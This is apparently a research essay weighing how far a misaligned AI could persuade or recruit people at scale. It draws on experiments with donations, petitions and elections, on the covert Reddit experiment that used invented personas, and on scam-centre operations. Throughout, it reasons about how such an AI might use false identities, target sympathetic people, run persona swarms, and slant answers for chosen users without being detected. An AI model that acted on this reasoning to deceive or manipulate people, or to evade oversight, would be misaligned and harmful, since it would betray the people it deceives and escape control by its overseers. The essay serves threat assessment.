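The researchers had also paid people to take part. At £12 an hour, a ten-minute chat costs about £2 in participants' wages, more than nine times what the AI raised in it. Outside an experiment, an AI has to find people who will talk to it for ten minutes unpaid. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" for this reason, and mentions an American campaign whose chatbot got a response from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. At that rate, a million conversations would take about 59 million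 first messages. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves warn that great persuasive skill does not bring unlimited reach.

The donors also already knew the charity, Save the Children, and could expect the researchers to pass the money on. An AI raising money for itself would have to invent an organisation or pretend to represent one that people trust. An unknown name would put donors off, and a real charity would have every reason to report an impostor.

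The experiment may understate how much an AI could raise, because nobody could give more than £1. AppcoUK's donors to Save the Children had given about £36 each over the years. If an AI could get gifts of that size from even one person in a hundred, a million conversations would bring in about £360,000. The experiment offers no evidence on whether it could, since a person who will give away a spare pound may refuse to give £36.

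### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey. Between five and ten months had passed since most of the conversations about policy, and the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. About four and a half months after receiving their first £1, people from the donation experiment received another and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. This time the researchers detected no effect of the earlier conversation.

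They had not planned the follow-up in advance, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. But effects also faded in other experiments. In British follow-ups to political chatbot experiments, around half the effect remained after one month, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), and in American ones a third did. David Rand, a senior author of those studies, pointed out that social scientists rarely find any effect after a month.

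The fading matters less if the AI wants a donation or a signature, because the effect then needs to last only a few minutes. But the £213,000 would come in only once. To raise it again, the AI would have to talk to the same million people again or find another million, and a second conversation might work less well than the first. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

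An AI that wanted lasting supporters would be worse off. If most of a conversation's effect disappears within months, the AI has to keep returning to people it has already won over, which takes up capacity it could have used on new people.

### Signing real petitions

Some of the same researchers had already studied political action in two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. These involved 14,779 people in the UK, some of whom took part in both. Participants chatted with an AI about a campaigning organisation's real petition, for example to protect trees, to end the suffering of mother pigs, or to let people seeking asylum work. The researchers told the AI to get the participant to sign without revealing that this was its aim. Afterwards a window opened in which people could sign by entering their name and email address, which went straight to the petition's website. A control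 group instead talked about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, before getting the same chance to sign.

The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Unlike the points on the opinion scale, these are shares of people, so the AI got about one person in eight to sign who otherwise would not have in one experiment, and about one in five in the other.

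Both rates are more than a hundred times the one in a thousand assumed for the last step of the invented campaign in the previous section. Much of the difference comes from how little the experimenters asked for and whom they asked. They had also paid for the two earlier steps, replying and staying in the conversation. Nobody had to decide whether to answer a stranger's message, and fewer than one participant in twenty dropped out after the conversation stage began. The experiments therefore measure the share of people who act when almost everyone replies and stays. They don't measure the reporting rate, since people who have agreed to take part in a study have little reason to report its chatbot.

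The researchers also asked participants for their opinions, and found no correlation between an AI's effect on what people think and its effect on what they do. Facts explained much of the change in opinion, as in the debater experiments, but there was no evidence that they explained the signatures. In the second petition experiment, the team tried eight approaches designed to produce action, such as appealing to empathy and outrage, helping people make a specific plan, and having them imagine regretting that they had done nothing. All eight worked better than the approach that had been best at changing opinions, and the differences among the eight were small.

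Readers therefore can't infer a conversion rate from the table of debaters and canvassers. An AI that moves opinions by 12.9 pp may get many people to act or hardly any. The finding about throughput may not apply to action either, because it concerns the claims that change opinions. The final step of the argument from numbers requires people to act, so most published experiments on AI persuasion measure the wrong outcome for testing it.

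### Finding people who already agree

The two kinds of effect were also strongest among different people. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was largest among participants who initially disagreed with the proposal, perhaps because those who already agreed could not shift much further. In the petition experiments, the AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause.

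These results fit the idea that conversations across a whole population work mainly by finding people who are already willing, and change few minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a million people support a cause, and that a conversation raises the share who sign by 40 percentage points among supporters and 5 points among everyone else. The AI then gains 120,000 signatures from supporters and 35,000 from the others. The average effect is 15.5 points, which is between the two measured results, and supporters account for more than three quarters of it.

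Once the AI has talked to the 300,000 supporters, a further conversation adds only an eighth as much as before.

An AI may not need a full conversation to find the supporters. The researchers identified them with a short question before the chat began. An AI that asked the same question first, and talked at length only to those who answered favourably, could collect 120,000 of the 155,000 signatures with 300,000 conversations. It might identify supporters with even less effort from membership lists or public posts. In that case, the number of people the AI can contact matters more than the number of long conversations it can hold.

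The comparison with the control group shows that search is only part of the explanation. Supporters in the control group had the same chance to sign the same petition, but fewer did, so the conversation had an effect beyond that of a simple request. The fundraising experiment is harder still to explain as pure search. People were randomly assigned to talk to the AI or a canvasser, so the two groups were on average equally sympathetic to Save the Children, yet the AI's conversations added three times as much. Donations therefore depend a good deal on how well the persuader talks, as well as on who the listener is.

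If sympathy comes first, the choice of cause matters. An AI that asked everybody to support the same cause would get little from people who did not care about it. With many instances, it could find out what each person cares about and ask for help with that. This differs from rewording one argument for different listeners, which *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) notes did little to change opinions in the largest earlier experiment. The method suits raising money, because donations for trees and for pigs can end up in the same account, but it does not suit collecting signatures, because 10,000 names on each of ten petitions are much less useful than 100,000 names on one. The AI would also need a plausible organisation behind every cause, and a suspicious donor could look up each invented one.

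All the acts in these experiments were small. People gave away part of a pound, or typed a name and an email address in support of something harmless. The most laborious request, in the first petition experiment, was a repetitive clicking task that earned the organisation 3 pence per click, up to £3. The researchers in both groups of experiments warn that the results may not extend to higher stakes, such as large or repeated donations. Renting a server for a stranger is a bigger favour than any of these, and letting a stranger into an employer's computers could end someone's career.

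Sympathizers who would do such things are presumably rare, so the AI would have to approach far more people to find one. Each person approached would also have more reason to report a serious request than a request to help the trees.

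## Tailoring and invented personas: the Reddit experiment

An AI could hold a million conversations that all make the same argument in the same voice. Tailoring each conversation and inventing a persona for it could persuade a larger share of people, but both take extra computing and give a suspicious listener more to check. One research team tried both on people who had not agreed to be in a study, using Reddit, a website of user-run discussion forums.

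### Covert replies on r/changemyview

The forum r/changemyview has nearly four million members. Someone posts an opinion, other people argue against it, and a poster who reconsiders gives the successful commenter a *delta*, written Δ. The change of mind can be partial, and the poster gives up nothing by awarding a delta. Ho (2025) reported that the forum describes itself as a "place to post an opinion you accept may be flawed". Its rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post. Because posters have asked for counterarguments, a persuader there does not have to get strangers to answer.

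From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the forum without telling anyone. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they did it. Software discarded posts that needed knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the others to one of three kinds of reply:

- For a *generic* reply, the models saw only the post.
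- For a *tailored* reply, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
- For a *community-style* reply, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

In all three cases, the software wrote 16 drafts and an AI judge chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and it appeared on the forum after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

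| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Written by ordinary users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI did far better than the ordinary users, but its tailored replies did only slightly better than its generic ones. The draft's results come from 478 posts, or about 159 for each kind of reply if the groups were equal, so the tailored replies earned roughly two more deltas than the generic ones. With groups that small, the true difference could be anything from about 7 percentage points in favour of generic replies to about 9 in favour of tailored ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tailoring works, though tailoring could still help a good deal.

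The lead over human users is also less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and dropped the 583 that later disappeared from the forum. Posters who had not changed their minds may have been more likely to delete their posts, so dropping them may have inflated the AI's rate. If none of the dropped posts had earned a delta, the rate for tailored replies would be about 8%, still three times the human figure. The researchers also compared the best of 16 drafts with everything ordinary users wrote, including careless one-line replies. A fairer comparison is with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The tailored replies still beat about 99% of them, and the generic replies did nearly as well.

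Sources give different counts of the comments the accounts posted. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, which the forum's moderators released with Reddit's permission. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or one delta for every 13 comments. That rate is lower than the draft's, probably because The Decoder's total includes comments that the draft left out.

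The comments in the archive are spread over 1,515 threads, so the AI almost never wrote twice in the same thread. The experiment therefore tested single public messages and hardly any conversations.

### What the false identities added

Some accounts pretended to have lived through what they were discussing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, in a thread about sexual violence against men. Another wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

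Such claims were common. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archive, and 43% of the comments were labeled as making a first-person claim to some identity. The accounts appealed to personal experience in 65% of comments but to formal qualifications in only 4%. This makes sense for an impostor, because readers can ask which university granted a degree but can't politely ask a stranger to prove they were raped.

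Readers also treat an invented experience as evidence. They reasonably give more weight to someone who was there, and are misled only because the experience is false. But the researchers did not randomly assign identities to replies, and the archive does not show which of the three groups a comment belonged to. It is therefore impossible to tell from the archive whether a comment with a false identity earned more deltas than the same argument would have earned without one.

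Other evidence suggests that seeming human may add little to an argument's effect. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief they held. It weakened those beliefs whether or not people recognized it as an AI. But the arguments were factual and the participants were paid. A plea for money from a supposed fellow sufferer might depend much more on who seems to be making it.

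More basically, a human persona let the AI take part in r/changemyview at all. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. The persona may therefore have mattered most at the first conversion step, where an AI that identified itself would have had no audience.

### How the experiment came to light

The draft reports that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments, but this is weaker evidence of a good disguise than it seems. When the moderators later revealed the experiment, in an announcement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), they said that the forum's Rule 3 would not apply to that discussion, because members would otherwise have worried that calling accounts fake broke the rule. Members who had suspicions during the experiment therefore had a reason not to post them on the forum. Even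 if none of the 1,061 posters was suspicious, the true reporting rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, three times the invented rate used earlier for a campaign of a million conversations.

Only 13 of about 34 accounts were still active when the researchers gave the moderators their list, because Reddit had removed the rest for breaking its terms of service. Yet the company's chief legal officer, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, said that Reddit did not know about the experiment until afterwards. A platform can evidently close more than half of a campaign's accounts, one by one, without recognizing that they are connected. This supports the earlier point that a slow operation may escape notice, at least at the rate of about a dozen comments a day.

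The experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. They also complained to the university that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments its ethics commission had approved to personalized ones without consulting the commission again. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but said that it had no power to stop publication and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that it was not responsible because the lead researcher had left before the experiment began.

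Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers apologized, took the draft offline and decided not to publish, so no journal has reviewed the figures in the table. Outsiders also cannot check how the researchers assigned comments to groups. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. Losing that trust would also hurt later persuaders, human or AI, who depended on it.

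### Controlled tests of tailoring

Detecting a small effect requires much larger groups, and the study published in *Science* in December 2025 had them, with 19 models and 76,977 people. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring. They gave some models the listener's initial rating of the issue and written explanation of that rating. They trained other models on conversations labelled with those answers and nine facts about the listener, such as age, gender and party. In the third, a separate model used all this information to choose among possible replies.

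Tailoring raised the average effect on opinions by 0.43 pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), from 8.5 pp to about 8.9. No method of tailoring gained more than 1 pp in any of the experiments. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect by 2.3 pp compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, which fits the later finding that AI's advantage over human debaters came from the density of its claims. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their *post-training*, the stage when a developer shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training, had effects 3.5 pp apart.

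An earlier and much smaller trial by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) suggests the opposite. They had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the AI debaters personal data about their opponents. According to Jaidka and Ahmed's summary, people who debated the AI with personal data changed their views more than those who debated humans, and the AI's advantage shrank without the data. But each of these comparisons included only 300 participants. A trial of that size can detect only fairly large effects, and often overestimates the ones it detects.

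Reviews of the field can't settle the matter yet. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Only one of the seven, the trial by Salvi and colleagues, tested tailoring. This is partly because the meta-analysis required a comparison with humans, which excluded studies that compared a tailored AI only with an untailored one. Its search also ended in May 2025, before the *Science* study appeared.

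The experiments' results differ partly because they measured tailoring against different baselines. Salvi and colleagues compared each AI with human opponents, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared the same kind of AI with and without personal information. The second comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether looking people up is worth an AI's effort.

Even an "untailored" AI in these tests had a good deal of information about its listener. On Reddit it had the poster's own account of what he believed and why. In the *Science* study the average conversation lasted seven turns, so the model could adapt its case to each objection. A person's stated reasons are probably a much better guide to what would change his mind than his age or his city. The experiments measured the value of adding a few facts to those reasons, so the small effect is not surprising. Responding to what the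 listener says is itself a kind of tailoring, and it seems to help. In the *Science* study, conversations moved opinions 41–52% more than a fixed 200-word message.

Years of private messages would contain things that nine demographic facts do not, such as debts, old quarrels and fears about a child's health. None of these experiments gave a model such information, so they don't test Amodei's expectation that an AI could gain deep influence by getting to know someone over years. The results are also averages over assigned issues. A model that had to argue about pensions, for example, could not use what it knew about a listener to pick a subject he cared about more.

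### Learning from earlier conversations

The same experiments also test premise 4, that copies of a model can share what they learn about which approaches work. Training models to imitate past successes did not help. The Zurich team's model trained on winning comments earned about half as many deltas as the other two groups, but those groups also used models from different developers, which could explain the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations and found no clear improvement.

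A *reward model* worked better. This second model was trained on 56,283 other conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. For two openly available models with ordinary chat training, this added 2.3 percentage points to an effect of 7.3 points. For leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8 points.

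This is close to the second use of many instances described earlier, which was to concentrate them on one listener. It makes the commercial models about 6% more persuasive but requires them to write twelve times as much. Anyone who can find more listeners would do better to use that computing for more conversations. If only one administrator can grant access, a 6% improvement might be worth having, though it would hardly change odds of 1 in 200,000.

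### When tailoring is worth its cost

Looking people up also reduces the number of conversations an AI can afford. If a person's last 100 posts and comments average 100 words each, a model has to read about 13,000 tokens, which costs four cents at the prices assumed earlier. This raises the cost of a five-cent conversation to nine cents. For $1,000, an AI could hold 20,000 plain conversations or about 11,000 tailored ones. The *Science* result amounts to a 5% gain in persuasive effect. Even if conversions rose by the same proportion, the plain conversations would persuade many more people.

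The answer changes when most of the cost comes from exposure. In the earlier invented example, reports added an average of $10 to the cost of each conversation. Spending another four cents on research would then raise the cost by 0.4% and win 5% more converts, as long as the research did not make people more suspicious. So an AI that is short of money has less reason to tailor than one that is short of safe opportunities.

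Choosing words to suit a listener is probably the least important use of that listener's history. The petition experiments, where most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, suggest that the history could be more useful for deciding whom to approach. None of the tailoring experiments tested this, because the researchers assigned people or posts at random. If posting histories showed which posters on r/changemyview were most willing to reconsider, an AI could reply only to them and raise its success rate without changing what it wrote, but the histories might not show this.

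The history could also guide which request the AI makes and which persona it adopts. Someone who writes about money troubles is unlikely to donate but might accept paid work that helps the AI. A lonely retired engineer might ignore a message about politics but answer an AI posing as a student who wants advice about a circuit. Nobody in these experiments measured the effect of such choices, so this part of the argument is an inference. It is plausible because a salesperson who could choose customers, products and introductions would surely sell more than one who could only adjust the wording of a fixed pitch.

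An account that changes its persona to suit each listener risks contradicting itself. The archive contains about 20 comments with identity claims per account, and anyone can normally read a Reddit user's past comments, so a reader who clicked on an account's name might have found claims that could not all be true of one person. Giving every listener a separate persona would avoid such contradictions, but each persona would need its own account and a believable past. A persona kept up for weeks also has to withstand many more questions than one used in a single Reddit comment, which has to be convincing only for the few minutes it takes to read.

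To choose well, an AI also needs information about people before sending the first message. Posters on r/changemyview had left years of opinions in public, but many other people write little under their own names. To learn about them, an AI would have to buy or steal records, or start a conversation and ask.

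## Reaching people who are not paid to talk: election persuasion

Most people in the experiments described so far were ready to listen, because researchers had paid them to chat or they had gone to a forum to hear counterarguments. Election campaigns have to reach people who did not ask to be contacted, so they provide better evidence about the first conversion step, getting a stranger to talk at all.

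### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

In December 2025, *Nature* published experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find*. They rated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and the researchers then randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to a press notice from Nature Asia.

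The chatbots had the most effect on people who opposed the candidate they promoted. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while people who already favoured a chatbot's candidate became only slightly more supportive. In Canada and Poland, opponents moved by up to about 10 points. In News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, a senior author, said that about one participant in 25 in the US, and one in ten in the other two countries, reported changing how they intended to vote. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates, though the experiments did not test this.

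A third of the American effect remained after a month, which amounts to little more than 1 point. Much of the effect again depended on facts. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the effect fell by more than half when the chatbot could not use them.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992. People have to receive a message before they can accept it. The *Nature* experiments measured the second step, because everyone who took part received the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put the two steps together and added a price:

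cost per persuaded voter = (cost of getting someone to talk + cost of running the model) ÷ share of listeners persuaded

They tested acceptance first. In December 2024 they recruited 5,198 people on Prolific and tried to persuade most of them that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that US states charge their own residents. One group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher talked about his students who could not afford college. Two other groups chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which told one group that it was an AI and the other that it was human. A control group watched an unrelated video.

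The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later. Claiming to be human made no measurable difference. This experiment is a cleaner test of a human persona than the Reddit experiment because the researchers assigned the persona at random, but it did not include invented experiences as dramatic as those on Reddit.

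A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a chatbot running a newer model with real campaign advertisements, 30 to 60 seconds long, on three political issues. The advertisements did about as well as the chatbot, and slightly better on one of the two measures.

The *Nature* results seem to contradict this, since the chatbots there had a larger effect than political advertisements usually do. But Chen and colleagues had told people to watch the advertisements carefully, which few voters do at home. The chatbots in their study also wrote only 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation, fewer than the unrestricted models in the debater experiments wrote in a single reply. If dense claims are what change opinions, these chatbots wrote too little to include many, and a current model with different instructions would probably be more persuasive.

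### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of getting people to chat with a bot. They bought two sets of advertisements from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that invited people to chat, and the second set offered them $1 to do so. They also calculated the cost of hiring people on Prolific. They counted anyone who typed at least one message as having had a conversation, and assumed that 100 conversations would gain five votes, in line with the lasting effect in their first experiment.

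| How the campaign finds people | Cost per person reached | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 for a chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement, no chat | $0.05 | $100 |

The published version of the framework, which Simon cites, gives $75 as the top of the range for chatbots.

In the unpaid version, advertising accounted for $3.63 of the $3.68 cost, and running the model accounted for the other five cents. A model that cost nothing to run would therefore lower the cost per vote only from $74 to $73. A chatbot that persuaded twice as many people would halve the cost per vote, and an advertisement that brought in twice as many people for the same money would nearly halve it. When conversations cost this little to run, almost all of the money goes to getting people's attention,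 and running more instances of the model does not make that cheaper.

The price of attention also removes most of the AI's advantage over a human in Herley's cost threshold. For a convert worth $1,000, an AI that pays $3.68 per conversation needs about one viable listener in 270, instead of the one in 20,000 it would need if attention were free. A human who pays the same for attention needs about one in 24. The AI can therefore profitably talk to groups in which viable people are about 11 times rarer than a human would need, down from nearly 800 times rarer if attention were free.

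The comparison with video advertising is much less reliable than the split between attention and computing. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's experimental effect would remain outside a study. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%, and they used the lowest. They also used a price of $50 per thousand views, although Google's figures were between $2.70 and $8.10. With the median answer and the same $50 price, advertising would gain a vote for about $7, far less than any of the chatbots. They assumed that the chatbots' whole experimental effect would remain, while noting that people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. A campaign that compared only the $48 and $100 estimates could easily choose the more expensive method.

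Finding enough people was also a problem. The paid advertisement reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them, less than 1%, typed at least two messages. At that rate, a campaign would have to show the advertisement to about 113 million people to get a million conversations. Chen and colleagues estimated that reaching 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the US, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain 5,500 votes.

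### Voters who get a call or a text

Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio in 2024, used an AI service to call voters. It made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. But Diemer recalls in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice that described itself as an AI volunteer.

Diemer thought that people disliked phone calls and disliked them more when the caller was an AI. His campaign did not try the same calls with a human voice, so nobody knows how much the AI label mattered. If it mattered a lot, a human persona would help most at the first step, as it may have on Reddit.

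Several campaigns tried AI text conversations with voters in the 2026 American midterm elections. Usually a human writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that runs such conversations for Democrats, said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, between one person in 200 and one in 50 has a long exchange, so a million long exchanges would take 50 to 200 million first messages.

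Vector's totals are also modest. Santalucia told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that it had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations. That is just over one conversation per hundred texts. If each conversation had lasted as long as a chat in the debater experiments, they would have taken about 8,000 hours in total. A well-organized campaign could do that without AI if 400 volunteers each worked 20 hours. The totals come from a company that sells the service, and they don't measure how many votes changed.

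Text messages also take away almost all of the AI's advantage in throughput, its greatest strength in the laboratory. Convos, another company in the business, advises campaigns to have the bot write a sentence, introduce itself and ask a question, because voters no longer put up with long political texts.

### The missing effect on elections

Simon argued in September 2026 that getting someone's attention is much harder than being persuasive. In November, Tadepalli looked for AI's effect in the midterm results. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the advertisements had changed many minds, he reasoned, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

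This is weak evidence about conversations, because an advertisement made with AI is still a broadcast and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Even if each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had the full lasting effect that Chen and colleagues measured, the firm would have gained only about 1,750 votes across several races, too few for any poll to detect. The midterms therefore can't show whether AI conversations persuade the voters who take part, but the firm's own figures support Simon's point that few voters take part.

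Experiments suggest that AI matches or beats professionals at persuasion. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) nevertheless places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, mainly because its influence in the world seems so small.

Linch and Simon disagree partly because they define persuasion differently. Linch includes seizing attention and building relationships, so by that definition an AI that nobody answers is a poor persuader. Simon treats attention as a separate bottleneck. If getting attention is mostly a skill, better models may learn it, which would lower the price of a conversation. If it depends mostly on how much time people have and how many others compete for it, a better model will gain much less.

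The sceptics' evidence also covers only persuasion attempts that somebody noticed. Tadepalli writes that he sees many bot accounts on Twitter and no sign that they persuade anyone, but he would not have recognized a convincing one as a bot. The Reddit experiment ran for months and became known only because the researchers disclosed it.

A covert campaign that changed how millions of people voted would produce a result that pollsters had to explain, even if it hid who was talking. A campaign that recruited a few hundred helpers would produce no such result, and a misaligned AI might need only that many. The lack of a visible effect on elections is therefore good evidence against mass persuasion but poor evidence against a search for a small number of recruits.

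### Covert accounts and swarms

Foreign governments have already tried covert persuasion with AI. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations, and, as Tadepalli recounts, none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. In many cases the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, because nobody else was replying.

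Those operations used much weaker models than today's, but better writing would not have helped much with posts that almost nobody read. OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects, and clumsy ones are probably easier to detect, so its reports probably understate how well such operations can work.

In January 2026 Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* about a more capable successor, swarms of AI personas. The personas would keep their identities over time, join online communities and coordinate to make opinions with little real support seem widely shared. Olejnik similarly argues that low costs and consistent personas let influence campaigns run continuously, which only well-funded states could manage before.

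A swarm could partly avoid the shortage of people willing to talk, because its personas can talk to each other while real people read along. Someone who would never answer a stranger's message may still notice what everyone in a group seems to think. The operators in OpenAI's first report tried a crude version of this when they replied to themselves. Their failure suggests that bots talking to each other still need an audience, which a swarm would have to find by joining groups that real people already read. The warning about swarms is a forecast, and the *Nature* and debater experiments can't test it because each participant talked to a single persuader.

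Every persona in a swarm also needs an account. Platforms can require a phone number or an identity document, and they can close accounts that behave alike. Outsiders also look for false accounts. Tadepalli mentions that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found hundreds arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China.

The counter-argument is that accounts are just another expense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an account costs $1 and lasts for 20 conversations before the platform closes it. The account then adds five cents to the cost of each conversation, as much as the model and far less than the $3.63 for attention. An account would have to cost about $73 to match the cost of attention. Phone checks are unlikely to make accounts that expensive, though a reliable check of identity documents might. In that case, an AI could pay real people to lend it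 their accounts, but any of them could report it.

People are more likely to answer someone with a history and friends in common, and a new account needs time to build these. An AI running many instances can build them for thousands of personas at once. But when a platform closes an established account, the AI loses months of work that money may not be able to replace quickly.

### Rivals with the same tools

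Both sides in an election can run chatbots. Waldron (2026) points out in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the *Nature* chatbots could move voters towards either side's candidate. If equally persuasive chatbots from opposing sides reached the same voters, much of their effect would presumably cancel out, though neither the *Nature* experiments nor those by Chen and colleagues had opposing chatbots argue with the same person.

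Competition between campaigns could also make people more expensive to reach. Chen and colleagues note that advertising prices tend to rise before a major election, when several campaigns bid for the same audience. If conversations became almost free for all the campaigns, each could afford to bid more for that audience.

Rivals offer less protection outside elections. A candidate's opponents know there is a campaign and have a strong reason to answer it. An AI that collects money for a fake charity, or asks someone to rent a server, has no organized opponent until somebody finds out what it is doing. Even then, an opponent has to get the attention of the same people, who may already have paid.

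### Advisers that people already consult

Nobody has to pay for people's attention when they start the conversation themselves, as ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users do. Buying one conversation with each user at the $3.63 that Chen and colleagues paid for attention would cost more than $4 billion.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* bases its argument on this kind of access. It describes a scenario in which an AI has become someone's most capable adviser. The AI lies in the same helpful tone it uses for everything else, and six other sources seem to confirm the lie, though all six trace back to the same AI. The person has no particular reason to check. Asking a trusted chatbot whether a stranger's message is a scam also becomes a weaker defence, since the chatbot might be another instance of the model that wrote the message.

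Voters already get political information this way. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* cites a Pew Research survey in which 79% of Americans under 30 said they at least occasionally see AI summaries when they search for information. About half found the summaries somewhat trustworthy. The column also tested Google's AI on the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey. When asked what the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, would do about healthcare, the AI cited nothing from his website, and its sources included two organisations that had endorsed his opponent. The column attributes the omission to the way his website was built, so the example shows how much an AI's choice of sources can matter even when nobody is trying to mislead.

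This reply to the sceptics is stronger than the one about secrecy, because an AI that people already use would avoid the main cost in Chen and colleagues' estimate. But the reply applies only to such an AI.

Such an AI is also easier to check than a persona that writes to strangers. Its developer can read the logs, and outsiders can ask it the same political question thousands of times and compare the answers. This test would probably detect a slant that appeared in every answer. An AI that slanted its answers only for a few carefully chosen users would be harder to catch, but it would give up the chance to influence most of its audience.

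## Long relationships run in parallel: romance-investment scams

Most of the conversations described so far lasted minutes, and the persuader wanted a pound, a signature or a vote. Few people would send their savings to a stranger after ten minutes, but some do after weeks of daily messages. The romance-investment scam industry comes closer than any other to running such long relationships in parallel. Someone the victim met online becomes a close friend or partner, then recommends an investment, usually in cryptocurrency, on a fake trading site. Criminal groups run these scams from guarded compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, where one worker may keep up dozens of false relationships at once.

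### How scam centres divide the work

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied how these groups organize the work and whether AI could take it over. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most as trafficking victims, and 30 had held higher positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and interviewed only people who were physically safe, so they heard mostly from people who had left the groups.

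Workers first message large numbers of strangers. Within a few exchanges, they find out who has money and who seems lonely or trusting, and they drop everyone else, much as Herley's email fraudsters put off people who would never pay. They keep up friendly conversations with the rest for weeks or months. Once a victim trusts the persona, the worker hands the conversation to a senior specialist, who brings up money. Other staff run the fake site and launder the proceeds.

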